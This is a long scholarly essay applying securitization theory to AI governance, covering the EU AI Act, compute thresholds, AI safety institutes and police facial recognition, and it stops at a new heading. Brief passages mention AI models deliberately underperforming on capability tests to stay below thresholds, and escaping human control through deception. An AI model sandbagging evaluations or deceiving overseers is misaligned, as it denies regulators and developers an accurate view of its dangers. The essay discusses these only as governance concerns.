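Corry's test case was climate change, which fits securitization theory badly. Oels (2012), in *From 'Securitization' of Climate Change to 'Climatization' of the Security Field*, describes how campaigners and governments spent years presenting it as a security threat. Al Gore, the former US vice-president, told Americans that humanity faced a choice between life and death. A 2003 study for the Pentagon outlined a scenario of mass migration, violent conflict and the breakdown of civilization. In 2007 Britain took the subject to the UN Security Council. Yet Oels found no evidence that governments had adopted extraordinary measures or bypassed democratic procedures, so by the Copenhagen School's standard the securitization had failed.

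Governments did respond to climate change, so it is odd to call its securitization "failed". A 2008 EU report called climate change a "threat multiplier", which suggests an emergency, but it recommended early-warning systems, a new climate treaty and help for other countries to adapt. These measures work slowly on the conditions that make harm possible. Corry reread the studies that claimed climate change had been securitized and argued that risk politics explained the evidence better. Oels instead preferred an explanation based on the daily routines of security professionals.

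Dutch flood policy shows how durable the politics of risk can be. Mees and Surian (2023), in *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens*, examined 19 national policy documents and interviewed seven policymakers and experts. Flood protection has its own law and commissioner, and a fund worth about €1.25 billion a year until 2032. Mees and Surian found signs of riskification in policy on water but not in policy on heat or drought. Heatwaves also kill people, so the severity of the danger can't fully explain the difference. The Dutch have fought floods for centuries and already had institutions and experts ready to treat water as a permanent problem.

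### Is riskification a form of securitization?

Corry insists that risk politics "is not an instance of securitisation", but others disagree. Thomas Diez and colleagues, whose approach Mees and Surian adopt, place riskification on the same scale as classical securitization, which they call "threatification". They treat riskification as the weaker degree, one that could lead to "a less extreme but permanent or indefinite state of emergency". Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024), in *Variations of riskification*, also put riskification between ordinary policymaking and classical securitization. They consider it just as worrying as the classical kind, because officials who see danger everywhere may come to want control over whole populations.

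Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells side with Diez when they write of "risk-based securitization", although they cite Corry for the category. They give two reasons to think President Biden's 2023 order on AI went beyond ordinary regulation. Officials did not manage AI as they manage other risks that seem less severe, and the order explicitly named national security as something AI could damage.

The dispute is partly about labels, but it affects some findings. Under Corry's definition, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's count of securitizing texts would exclude the American ones that refer only to risk. The rest would come mostly from defence bodies and a few alarmed scientists and essayists.

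Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend managing risks instead of identifying threats, and they want governments to bring AI into conventional policymaking without routinely securitizing it. Corry could accept both recommendations. By their own definition, though, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are recommending a milder form of what they warn against. The same problem affects anyone who wants desecuritization. When a government stops talking about enemies and starts fixing vulnerabilities, Corry would say it has left securitization behind, while Diez would say it has only moved to a milder form of it.

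The best argument for putting risk and threat on a single scale is that governments mix them. They can manage terrorism as a risk, with watch lists and probability scores, and suspend people's rights at the same time. In *Emergency measures?*, McDonald (2024) compares how governments handled terrorism and climate change, and finds that only terrorism led them to adopt exceptional measures. McDonald attributes this partly to how immediate each danger was, whether a state could act against it alone, and what action would cost, but most of all to ideology, because governments were already committed to seeing terrorism as an existential threat and climate change as something less. If so, the grammar of a speech may follow from what a government already wants to do.

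McDonald's point about acting alone fits AI quite well. The US government could restrict chip exports without anyone's permission, but it could not make the rest of the world stop training large models.

Corry's separation of riskification from securitization is still more useful for AI than a single scale, on which a government can hardly take a danger seriously without securitizing it to some degree. A term that covers both dike maintenance and martial law explains little about either. But the separation works only if researchers look at measures as well as words. When officials remove a protection that people normally have, the measure is exceptional even if every document about it uses the word "risk".

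### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the clearest large-scale case of AI governed as a risk. Lingevičius studied 75 documents that EU institutions published on AI between 2018 and 2024 and interviewed people involved in the policy. The documents contain all three of Corry's elements: referent objects (fundamental rights, the democratic political system and safety), harms (including discrimination and intrusion into people's lives) and a governance programme (human oversight, regulation and formal assessments). Lingevičius adds a fourth, international engagement, because EU institutions also present AI as a contest in which Europe has to find a place.

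The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers of risk. It prohibits uses that pose an unacceptable risk, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It allows high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, only if providers meet strict conditions before selling them. For limited-risk systems, including most chatbots, it requires transparency, so that people know they are dealing with a machine. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, are largely unregulated. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* analyses these tiers through the legal principles of precaution and proportionality.

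The EU adopted the top tier's bans through ordinary legislation after three years of argument, and they target practices rather than an enemy. This suggests that they are not a response to a threat, even though a ban leaves little room for trade-offs. Below that tier, the Act aims to reduce harm to a level that society will tolerate, whereas a state facing an invasion would not set a tolerable level.

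The AI Act departs from Corry's model in one respect. In climate adaptation, the city that might flood is also what officials rebuild, so the referent object and the governance-object are the same. The Act protects citizens and their rights, but most of its duties fall on the companies that make and use AI systems. It addresses the source of harm more than people's vulnerability to it. One could reply that the governance-object is European society as a whole, which builds and buys the systems that endanger it. That is reasonable, but it makes the term so broad that almost any product regulation would fit the model.

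Lingevičius argues that deciding which uses belong in which tier is a political choice, even when officials present it as a technical one. Zamani and Rousaki reach a similar conclusion from the wording of the Act, which they find is not neutral. They examine how it constructs "risk objects" while dealing with the competing demands of human rights and migration management.

By the end of 2026 the Act was only partly in operation. Its bans had applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to start that month too, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of them by up to sixteen months,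 largely because the technical standards were not ready. Its willingness to wait for standards suggests that officials did not see AI as an emergency.

Barquet and colleagues found a comparable lack of urgency in climate adaptation. Officials in Dordrecht (Netherlands), Halmstad (Sweden), and Stavanger and Bergen (Norway) measured, modelled and monitored climate risks. This approach sidelined wider social questions and, they argue, may hinder the more ambitious changes the problem requires. Risk politics can therefore create too little urgency, the opposite of the permanent emergency that Diez and colleagues describe.

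### Security reasoning inside a risk law

The AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments most readily describe these uses in terms of threats, so their exclusion makes the EU's treatment of AI look calmer than it otherwise might.

Mügge (2023), in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, doubted that the exclusion would keep security out. Software that recognizes objects can be used in a shop or a drone, and officials who choose security whenever they are in doubt could bring a very wide range of products into security policy. Writing in 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the law, Mügge identified two ways security concerns could enter. One was police use, because the Commission's draft banned most facial recognition in public places but made exceptions for law enforcement. The other was US pressure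 on Europe to join an alliance against China instead of developing its own "human-centric" approach.

The alliance would have changed the purpose of regulation. Officials who want trade try to align their rules with those of other countries, since everyone can gain from a larger market. Once they think about rivals, they ask who gains more and become reluctant to share knowledge. Mügge expected this to weaken the EU, whose influence over other countries' rules comes from the size of its market. Russia, for instance, matters little as a buyer or seller of digital technology but a great deal as a source of cyberattacks.

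Mügge was right about the police. The final Act bans them from using live facial recognition in public places except to find missing persons, prevent terrorist attacks and trace suspects in serious crimes, and these uses must be necessary and proportionate. Despite pressure from Washington, the EU passed a law that has no federal equivalent in the United States. This does not contradict Mügge, who had called the contest undecided.

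Mügge also uses "securitization" in a deliberately loose sense, to mean any shift towards putting security ahead of rights or profit. Nobody had to claim that Europe's survival was at stake to win the police exceptions, so the Copenhagen School would not count them as securitization. They are still significant because, for the sake of security, they relaxed a ban meant to protect people's rights, and they came from the same ordinary bargaining as the rest of the Act.

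### Biden's order and the companies' own rules

In the United States, the nearest equivalent was Biden's executive order of October 2023. It required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which no developer was known to have used at the time. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and how it had performed in safety tests. The order was aimed at models that might help non-experts make biological weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks or escape human control through deception. These are conditions that make harm possible, and the order dealt with them by collecting information, without stopping anyone from training a model.

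Biden's officials relied on the Defense Production Act to ask companies for test results. Congress passed the law in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could direct industry towards military needs. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the same law. The case gives some support to the view that risk and threat lie on a single scale, because a government that invokes a security law to manage a risk makes it easier for the next one to invoke it against a supposed threat.

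Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Corry associates riskification with long-term precaution, and an order that the next president can revoke is badly suited to that. The Dutch put their flood programme into law and gave it a fund. The bills before Congress would likewise put American AI rules into law.

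AI companies had meanwhile begun to write rules for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with frameworks of their own. These documents name dangerous capabilities, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and describe how the company will test for each one and what safeguards it will apply if a model has it. This reasoning is almost pure riskification, because it doesn't depend on an enemy, it concerns harm that has not happened, and the safeguards increase with the danger. In Corry's terms, though, the companies are an unusual case because they both run the governance programme and have to obey it.

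The first version of Anthropic's policy also included something closer to an emergency measure, a promise to pause training if the company's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the unilateral promise and put more weight on publishing its plans and risk assessments. Such a promise is hardest to keep when a pause is needed, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to competitors that don't.

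While the promises weakened, governments made the frameworks less voluntary. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. In Europe, companies can show they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice, which also commits developers of the most advanced models to such a framework. A company can still choose many of its own thresholds, but regulators can now act if it ignores them.

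### Can extinction be governed as a risk?

All these measures depend on people accepting some remaining danger, which is harder when the danger is human extinction. Hobson and Corry point out that the concept of risk comes from insurance and the private sector, while security has traditionally belonged to the state. An insurer can compensate one family for a fire because thousands of other families paid premiums and had no fire, but after human extinction no one would be left to pay or be compensated.

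Averages are misleading here too. If an AI system had a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll would be eight million deaths, even though the only possible outcomes are that nobody dies or everyone does. A regulator who accepts a certain rate of road deaths can learn from the figures and tighten the rules, but nobody could do that after an extinction.

Small remaining risks also add up. If the chance of extinction were a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction within a century would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. At 1% a year, it would be about 63%. An annual risk that seems tolerable could therefore be intolerable if policy accepts it indefinitely.

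Extinction resembles a threat because preventing it can take priority over everything else. Wæver's point that other policies cease to matter if the state does not survive applies even more strongly to a species. But Corry separated risks from threats by the kind of cause, not the size of the harm, and people who fear extinction from AI describe both kinds, which the same campaigner may do in one speech. A superintelligent system with aims of its own would be a direct cause of harm, as a threat is, and in many accounts it behaves much like an enemy. Hasty training, poor tests and competition between companies are risks, because they are conditions that could allow such a system to appear. Describing the danger as a threat supports preventing anyone from building the system, while describing it as a risk supports better tests and slower releases.

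Hobson and Corry think that existential risk researchers have merged the ideas of threat and risk without noticing. Threats provide urgency because they are close and direct, while risks can be distant and uncertain, and they are endless. Treating risks as threats in security politics therefore extends the urgency of an emergency to a far wider range of problems. Hobson and Corry cite *Politics of Catastrophe*, a 2011 book by Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster, for the view that risk spreads general unease, multiplies security measures and makes the exception normal. A state of emergency against an enemy can end when the enemy surrenders, but emergency powers aimed at the conditions that make a catastrophe possible would have no natural end.

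So far AI policy offers little evidence of this outcome. Trump cancelled the reporting duties, the Commission proposed delaying its rules and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which suggests that precaution has been too easy to abandon. The warning applies better to proposals, particularly Nick Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance, than to current law. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two critics within the field of existential risk, have objected that Bostrom recommends exceptional measures against conditions that merely make a catastrophe possible.

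Lawmakers have mostly dealt with extinction by regulating things that might come before it. The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The European code of practice lists loss of control over an AI system, along with cyberattacks and biological weapons, among the risks for companies to assess and reduce. Astronomers treat asteroids similarly. They catalogue the large ones and calculate their paths on a routine budget, although a big enough impact could end civilization.

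Dangerous abilities in AI may be harder to detect than asteroids, which follow predictable paths and don't hide from telescopes. The thresholds in a safety framework are useful only if tests reveal dangerous abilities before they do irreversible harm. A model that performed worse in a test than it could, or gained a dangerous ability suddenly, might appear to stay below every threshold. Governing even extinction as a risk is therefore reasonable if one expects clear warnings, but expecting none is a good reason to demand a ban.

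## Do routine security institutions matter more than speeches about AI?

Governing AI as a risk involves routinely testing models, updating lists of dangerous capabilities and deciding which results to act on. The French political scientist Didier Bigo thinks that this kind of daily work by security professionals does more to turn something into a security issue than any speech about survival. He developed this account of routine securitization by studying migration and policing.

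Researchers can test whether routine security institutions matter more than speeches about AI by studying both the government bodies that check AI for security dangers and the police forces and border agencies that use AI to look for dangerous people.

### Security as daily work

In a 2002 article on security and immigration, Bigo asked why European governments kept treating migrants as a danger after a decade of academic criticism. He looked at the people who manage security for a living rather than at politicians' language, which many critics assumed would change once politicians understood the harm. These security professionals include police officers, border guards, intelligence services, soldiers who needed a new role after the Cold War, and companies that sell surveillance equipment. They compete for budgets and missions, and an agency that gets the others to accept its view of what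 is dangerous tends to win more of both.

Bigo calls this arena a field, a term from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. *‘Securitization’ revisited* explains that people's influence in a field depends on their "capital", which can be money, rank or a reputation for expertise. People in a field also share habits of thought and behaviour that are hard to change. Researchers who study security this way are often called the Paris School, although few of them fit the label neatly.

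In Bigo's account, an agency earns authority by fighting terrorists, spies or counterfeiters. It then uses the same files, profiles and wiretaps on people who are none of these, such as migrants or citizens with foreign parents. If agencies link their databases, an official looking for a terrorist may also see visa applicants, and the two start to look like parts of one problem. Bigo calls the result a security continuum. It spreads unease about whole groups of people without anyone declaring an emergency, and the officials may sincerely believe they are only responding to new threats.

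Security tools matter as much as the people who use them. Thierry Balzacq found that linking the European Union's databases extended the reach of the security field and led some officials to see themselves as security professionals. Jef Huysmans, another scholar in this tradition, argues that technology often comes before the political argument and shapes it. *FRONTEX and the Securitization of Migrants through Practices* (Léonard, 2011) applied the approach to the EU's border agency by examining its activities.

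Bigo (2024), in *The Future Perfect of Suspicion and Prediction as a Dispositive of Security*, extends the argument to algorithms. Police, border guards and electronic intelligence agencies, which Bigo calls guilds, share some databases but search them for different people. All of them believe that past data can reveal what somebody will do. An algorithm can put people on a list because they resemble others already on it, and they then have to show there is no reason to suspect them. The "future perfect" in the title is the tense of "will have done", and it refers to officials acting against a predicted crime as though it had already happened.

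Bigo's account of security professionals and Corry's riskification both involve risk, but they describe different practices. Riskification makes a society less vulnerable to a harm, whoever might cause it, as a building code makes a wooden town safer from fire. The professional guilds Bigo describes score individuals and watch those who resemble known offenders.

Bigo's evidence for the newer argument is uneven. One example is PredPol, an American company that he says sold crime-prediction software for over twenty years. PredPol opened in 2012 and closed in 2023, by then under another name. Its software used mathematics adapted from the study of earthquake aftershocks to forecast where crimes would happen, and did not compile lists of suspects. The forecasts could still lead police to send more patrols to the same neighbourhoods, but that is a different harm from the one Bigo describes.

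### Does this make "security" too broad?

Bigo argues that securitization needs neither the decisive speech nor the break with normal politics that the Copenhagen School looks for. Tugba Basaran's research, which *‘Securitization’ revisited* discusses, shows why the break can be a poor test. Governments have used ordinary laws to create special waiting zones for foreigners inside airports, even though these zones look like exceptional measures.

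Bigo's approach also avoids the problem of finding an audience, because an official can add a name to a database without persuading the public. It changes the remedy too. Wæver hoped politicians could desecuritize an issue by no longer presenting it as a threat, but if Bigo is right, the databases, contracts and job descriptions will stay in place even after they do.

An obvious objection is that this defines "security" too broadly for the theory to be tested. If everything security agencies do counts as securitization, each new database confirms the theory and no evidence could refute it. Wæver objected to wider definitions of security for much the same reason.

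Weak methods make this worry more serious. Baele and Jalea (2023), in *Twenty-five Years of Securitization Theory*, reviewed 171 articles from 15 journals. Only 82 had empirical content, 48 of those followed an identifiable method, and 13 fully explained and justified it. But the review covers securitization research as a whole, including studies of speeches, so it doesn't show that Bigo's followers are less careful than other securitization researchers.

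Researchers can test this account if they state their predictions in advance. Routine should matter more than speech where security work begins before politicians call something a threat, or continues after they change their minds. It should matter less where mandates and budgets closely follow what politicians say.

### Two AI institutes change their names

Britain's AI Safety Institute began with a speech, which Bigo's theory would not predict. In October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the institute in a speech that quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction. Days later the Biden administration announced an American institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency of the Commerce Department.

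Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. In February, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced that the British institute would become the AI Security Institute. In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American body into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| | AI Security Institute (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A new team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office | The first director had left in February 2025, before the change of name |
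| Remit | Serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, with no focus on bias or freedom of speech | Voluntary testing agreements with companies, tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and assessments of foreign AI systems |
| Partners | Closer work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the national security agencies | The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies |

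The institutes changed less than their new names suggest. Kyle said the British institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. By May 2024 the institute had tested models for hacking ability and for knowledge of chemistry and biology that could help an attacker. The American institute formed a task force with defence, energy and homeland security officials in November 2024, seven months before Lutnick's announcement. In both countries the security work began before the renaming, as Bigo would expect.

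The American testing body also survived the change of administration, even though Trump revoked Biden's executive order. Its work testing AI for weapons and hacking risks probably helped, because an administration hostile to talk of "AI safety" could still support it.

CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025, shows how routine technical testing can define a danger. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions, and that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models. The second measure turns a chatbot's political answers into a security defect that officials can count. The Chinese government has a similar worry about ChatGPT.

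The institutes fit Bigo's account less well in other respects. Many of their researchers came from machine learning rather than the police or intelligence services, and both institutes were in civilian departments at the start of 2026. The British institute also kept working on problems that involve no human enemy. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Sunak's speech explains why Britain had an institute, but the staff's established routines are a better guide to what it did after politicians renamed it.

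### Watchlists and cameras

Police and border agencies use AI mainly to sort people. *Technology at the Borders* (2025) describes European states using or testing systems that forecast migration across the Mediterranean and make automated decisions on applications. The Mixed Migration Centre argues that private companies increasingly set the agenda, because governments often can't build such systems themselves. In *The socio-genesis of a guild of ‘digital technologies’ justifying transnational interoperable databases*, Bigo (2020) asks whether digital specialists are now reshaping the field of security professionals.

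Much of this work attracts little public attention until something goes wrong. In June 2019 hackers attacked a subcontractor of US Customs and Border Protection. Migration Information Source's *As Governments Build Advanced Surveillance Systems to Push Borders Out* reports that the attack exposed tens of thousands of travellers' facial images and number plates, along with blueprints of the surveillance system. A researcher looking only for speeches about dangerous travellers could easily have missed the system.

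The best-documented case comes from South Wales, where a resident took the police to court. From 2017 the force used cameras at sports events, concerts and shopping streets. Software measured the faces of passers-by and checked the measurements against a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. The watchlists could include suspects and missing people, but also people of possible interest to intelligence. If a face didn't match, the system deleted its measurements almost immediately. By spring 2019 the force may have scanned around 500,000 faces.

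Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed the cameras had scanned him while he was shopping in Cardiff in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. He lost at first but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. The judges found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also failed to check properly whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the judges did not find its use of the cameras disproportionate, and their ruling allowed the police to fix the legal problem by writing clearer policies.

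Nobody had declared an emergency in Cardiff. The police relied on their general powers, and the technology spread well before Parliament passed a dedicated law. In August 2025 the Home Office announced ten new facial recognition vans for seven forces. It opened a consultation on a specific legal framework that December, more than eight years after the first trials. This supports Huysmans's point that technology can come before the political argument. It also shows how officials can, without a securitizing speech, weaken an ordinary protection, in this case the ability to walk through a city unidentified.

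The case gives less support to Bigo's claims about prediction. The police used the cameras to find people they had already listed, not to forecast what anyone would do. Judges also imposed limits, which suggests that security professionals don't control the field as completely as Bigo's more pessimistic passages imply.

### Measuring the language of AI governance

Guo and Zhang try to connect speeches with routines. They accept that politicians can securitize AI by describing it as a threat, and ask what happens when that claim reaches a bureaucracy. They use the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of a dispositif, the set of laws, institutions, procedures and techniques that makes something governable. For example, officials can't inspect "safety" directly, but they can inspect a certificate or require a company to register its model.

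Guo and Zhang expected the same alarm about AI to produce different responses in the EU, the United States and China because of their existing institutions. The EU would treat AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system whose risks each sector manages, and China as a service whose output must not disturb social order.

To test this, they built their word networks from terms that appeared within the same window of 15 tokens, counting a set phrase such as "high risk" as one token. To find out whether two terms met more often than chance would predict, Guo and Zhang used normalized pointwise mutual information:

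NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means they appear only together. Guo and Zhang removed links with low scores, but links to some important words, including "AI" and "safety", could be kept if their raw count was high enough.

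Degree centrality is the share of the other terms in a network to which a term is linked. The published values are all multiples of 1/49, which implies that each network has 50 terms and allows a conversion back into numbers of links:

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected term | "high_risk" | "risk" | *anquan* (safety and security) |
| Degree centrality | 0.367 | 0.388 | 0.286 |
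| Links to the other 49 terms | 18 | 19 | 14 |
| Links for "safety" or *anquan* | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The differences are smaller than the decimals make them look. "Risk" leads the American network by one link over "right" and "AI". *Anquan* has the same number of links as "safety" has in each of the other two networks, and it ranks first in the Chinese network only because the other terms there have fewer.

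Guo and Zhang also call *anquan* a bridge between technical and political terms, but their betweenness scores give this little support. Betweenness measures how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others. *Anquan* scores 0.051, almost the same as "safety" in the American texts (0.050) and far below the Chinese terms for "research and development" (0.298) and "algorithm" (0.286).

The European result is stronger than the American one. Guo and Zhang look for the procedures at the core of each system using eigenvector centrality, which gives a term a high score if its neighbours also score highly. In the EU texts, the leading terms are "conformity assessment" (0.455) and "notified body" (0.451), an organization that checks whether products meet the rules. This matches how the AI Act treats many high-risk systems. In the American texts, "finance" scores 0.401 despite appearing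 only six times, so a few lists of economic sectors may account for much of the result.

Guo and Zhang conclude from these patterns that the three powers govern different things under the same name, a condition they call structural incommensurability. They think technical adjustments alone cannot overcome it. The word counts don't support a claim that strong, because governments can classify the same model differently and still agree on a test for it. British and American institute staff, for instance, jointly tested a new Claude model in November 2024. Their work shows that people who share methods can sometimes work together without sharing a legal category. It doesn't show that cooperation with China would be as easy, since Britain is a close ally of the United States and is not in the study.

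Foucault's dispositif includes "the said as much as the unsaid", but a word network captures only what somebody wrote down. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts describe an ideal that officials may not follow, and recommend case studies and fieldwork to check. In the Chinese texts, for example, the word for "filing" appears near *anquan* in 44 of the 45 windows that contain it. This doesn't show how many companies filed their models, how closely officials examined them or whether they rejected any. A network built from British policy papers also wouldn't have shown whom the police in Cardiff had put on their watchlists.

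## What happens when AI security is left to technical experts?

Judges could make the South Wales police rewrite their rules because anyone can understand a camera comparing a face with a list. Outsiders find it much harder to question a security measure when the danger lies in software or mathematics that few people can follow. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009) studied this problem in computer security in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*. They called it technification to present a security issue as one that only technical experts can settle, which takes it out of political debate.

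### Cyber security and the attacks on Estonia

The Copenhagen School's 1998 book dismisses the Pentagon's warnings about hackers because they had no cascading effects on other security issues. Hansen and Nissenbaum thought this judgement was out of date. By 2008 the United States had a national strategy for cyberspace, and NATO was backing a cyber defence centre in Estonia, where a wave of attacks had taken place the year before.

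In spring 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial from the centre of Tallinn to a military cemetery. Many members of the country's Russian minority saw this as a threat to their status. Police arrested 1,300 people during the demonstrations that followed, and one person died. Attackers then disabled Estonian websites by flooding them with traffic. The sites included those of the president, parliament, news media and the two largest banks.

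Hansen and Nissenbaum found that people securitized the cyberattacks on Estonia partly through hypersecuritization, the use of disaster scenarios in which a damaged network brings down banks, government and the armed forces almost at once. Barry Buzan coined the term for exaggerated threats, but Hansen and Nissenbaum dropped exaggeration from the definition because calling a threat exaggerated assumes the analyst knows how big it really is. No such disaster had happened, so speakers made historical comparisons, such as warning of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". In Estonia, a government consultant described the attacks as an attempt to send the country back to the Stone Age, and newspapers called them the first war in cyberspace.

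Such scenarios are easier to believe when they resemble something familiar. Hansen and Nissenbaum use the term everyday security practices for appeals to ordinary experience, such as a stolen card number or a computer virus. These appeals are also used to enlist people in protecting the network and to warn that a careless user can endanger everyone else. When Estonians couldn't reach their bank or read the news, people abroad got an idea of what cyberwar might mean for their own lives. Didier Bigo's daily work of security differs in that it concerns professionals rather than the public.

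Technification made computer experts responsible for explaining the cyberattacks on Estonia and defending against them. Newspapers repeated technical claims that the attacks came from about fifty countries and had infected up to a quarter of the world's computers, figures that few readers could assess. Estonian officials described the hacking as terrorism. Together, the technical claims and the talk of terrorism kept the Russian minority's grievances out of international coverage, and a dispute about history and citizenship came to be treated as a problem of network defence.

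The securitization succeeded only in part. Nobody could prove that the Russian government had ordered the attacks. NATO did not treat them as an armed attack on a member, but it adopted a cyber defence policy within a year.

### When does relying on experts become technification?

Every government relies on experts, and most of the time this is harmless. An engineer can tell a town how high a dike must be to hold back a once-in-a-thousand-year flood, and how much more it would cost to prepare for a once-in-ten-thousand-year flood. But the choice of dike also depends on what else the town wants to do with the money and how much danger its people will accept, so the engineer's expertise can't settle it. Technification begins when somebody presents one height as simply the correct answer.

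Hansen and Nissenbaum think that treating security as a matter for technical experts, which they call technification, makes a policy harder to challenge than a dramatic speech does. A president who demands emergency powers openly gives opponents something to oppose, whereas a technical standard attracts less notice, and people who question it first have to show that they understand it. Hansen and Nissenbaum describe cyber security as a "double move out of the political realm" because securitization and technification each remove an issue from debate.

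They also warn against confusing technification with desecuritization. A government may stop talking about an emergency and pass the matter to a technical body, which makes politics calmer. But if citizens still can't argue about the policy, the issue has not returned to ordinary politics.

### The choice inside a compute threshold

AI developers can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, so lawmakers have used this number to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

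A common rule of thumb for estimating the number is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, the model learns from. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly four times the European threshold and well below the American one.

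Nothing about Llama itself explains the difference. If the threshold is too high, dangerous models escape examination, and if it is too low, developers of harmless models pay for unnecessary tests. Officials can't settle how many unnecessary tests are worth running to catch one dangerous model by counting operations, because that is a value judgment. Biden's officials set a much stricter threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These models tend to be smaller, so the general threshold would have missed them, but officials also had to decide that biology deserved special caution.

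The European threshold partly reflects which companies were ahead when negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. At the time, the European Commission expected it to cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The Commission can change the threshold, and the European Parliament and member governments can object, so politicians have kept some control. But few voters would recognize that a debate over its exponent is about how much danger they should accept.

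Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things like hack a well-defended network, involve a similar choice, because someone has to decide how bad an outcome must be before it matters. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework set the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while California's law sets it at more than fifty people or a billion dollars.

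Someone also has to decide how to act on test results. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI still planned to release it broadly, at first limiting its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. The tests may have measured those abilities accurately, but OpenAI itself decided that the remaining danger was acceptable.

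### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies should not decide how much risk from AI is acceptable. Both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should measure a danger and leave society to decide how much of it to tolerate. He saw it as a sign of autocracy when experts also made that decision.

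For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people already accept in daily life. If all 340 million Americans faced that maximum, 34,000 would die each year. Many people would object to that figure, and publishing it lets them do so.

Khlaaf and Myers West find no equivalent for AI. They say companies have instead set their own risk tolerances and used the race with China to justify loose ones. If losing the race is the worst possible outcome, almost any risk from putting AI into weapons or power grids looks worth taking. Commercial secrecy and military classification make it hard for outsiders to check the results.

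Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse companies of using the vocabulary of safety engineering without its rigor. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In older industries, the safety limit is set first. For example, emergency shutdown equipment may be allowed to fail no more than once in every thousand times it is needed. Engineers then write a safety case to show that the equipment meets that limit. According to them, Google DeepMind's framework reverses this order by using the safety case to help set the limit. They add that a general test of an AI model provides little evidence of its safety in a specific military system. Aviation authorities, similarly, approve particular aircraft designs rather than flying machines in general.

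Their account of nuclear history is too flattering. Until the mid-1970s one federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated American nuclear power. Its successor as regulator adopted numerical safety goals only in 1986, almost thirty years after the first full-scale commercial reactor opened. Starr had worked to commercialize nuclear power, so he had a stake in the limit he recommended.

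A number would also be harder to justify for AI, because engineers can test a valve thousands of times, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a failure rate. Demanding a figure could produce one that only looks scientific. Khlaaf and Myers West also treat many dangerous capabilities as speculative, which was easier to do before AI models broke into real companies' systems in 2026. Their main argument still holds, because better evidence of a danger doesn't determine how much of it the public should bear.

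### Companies that build the danger and warn of it

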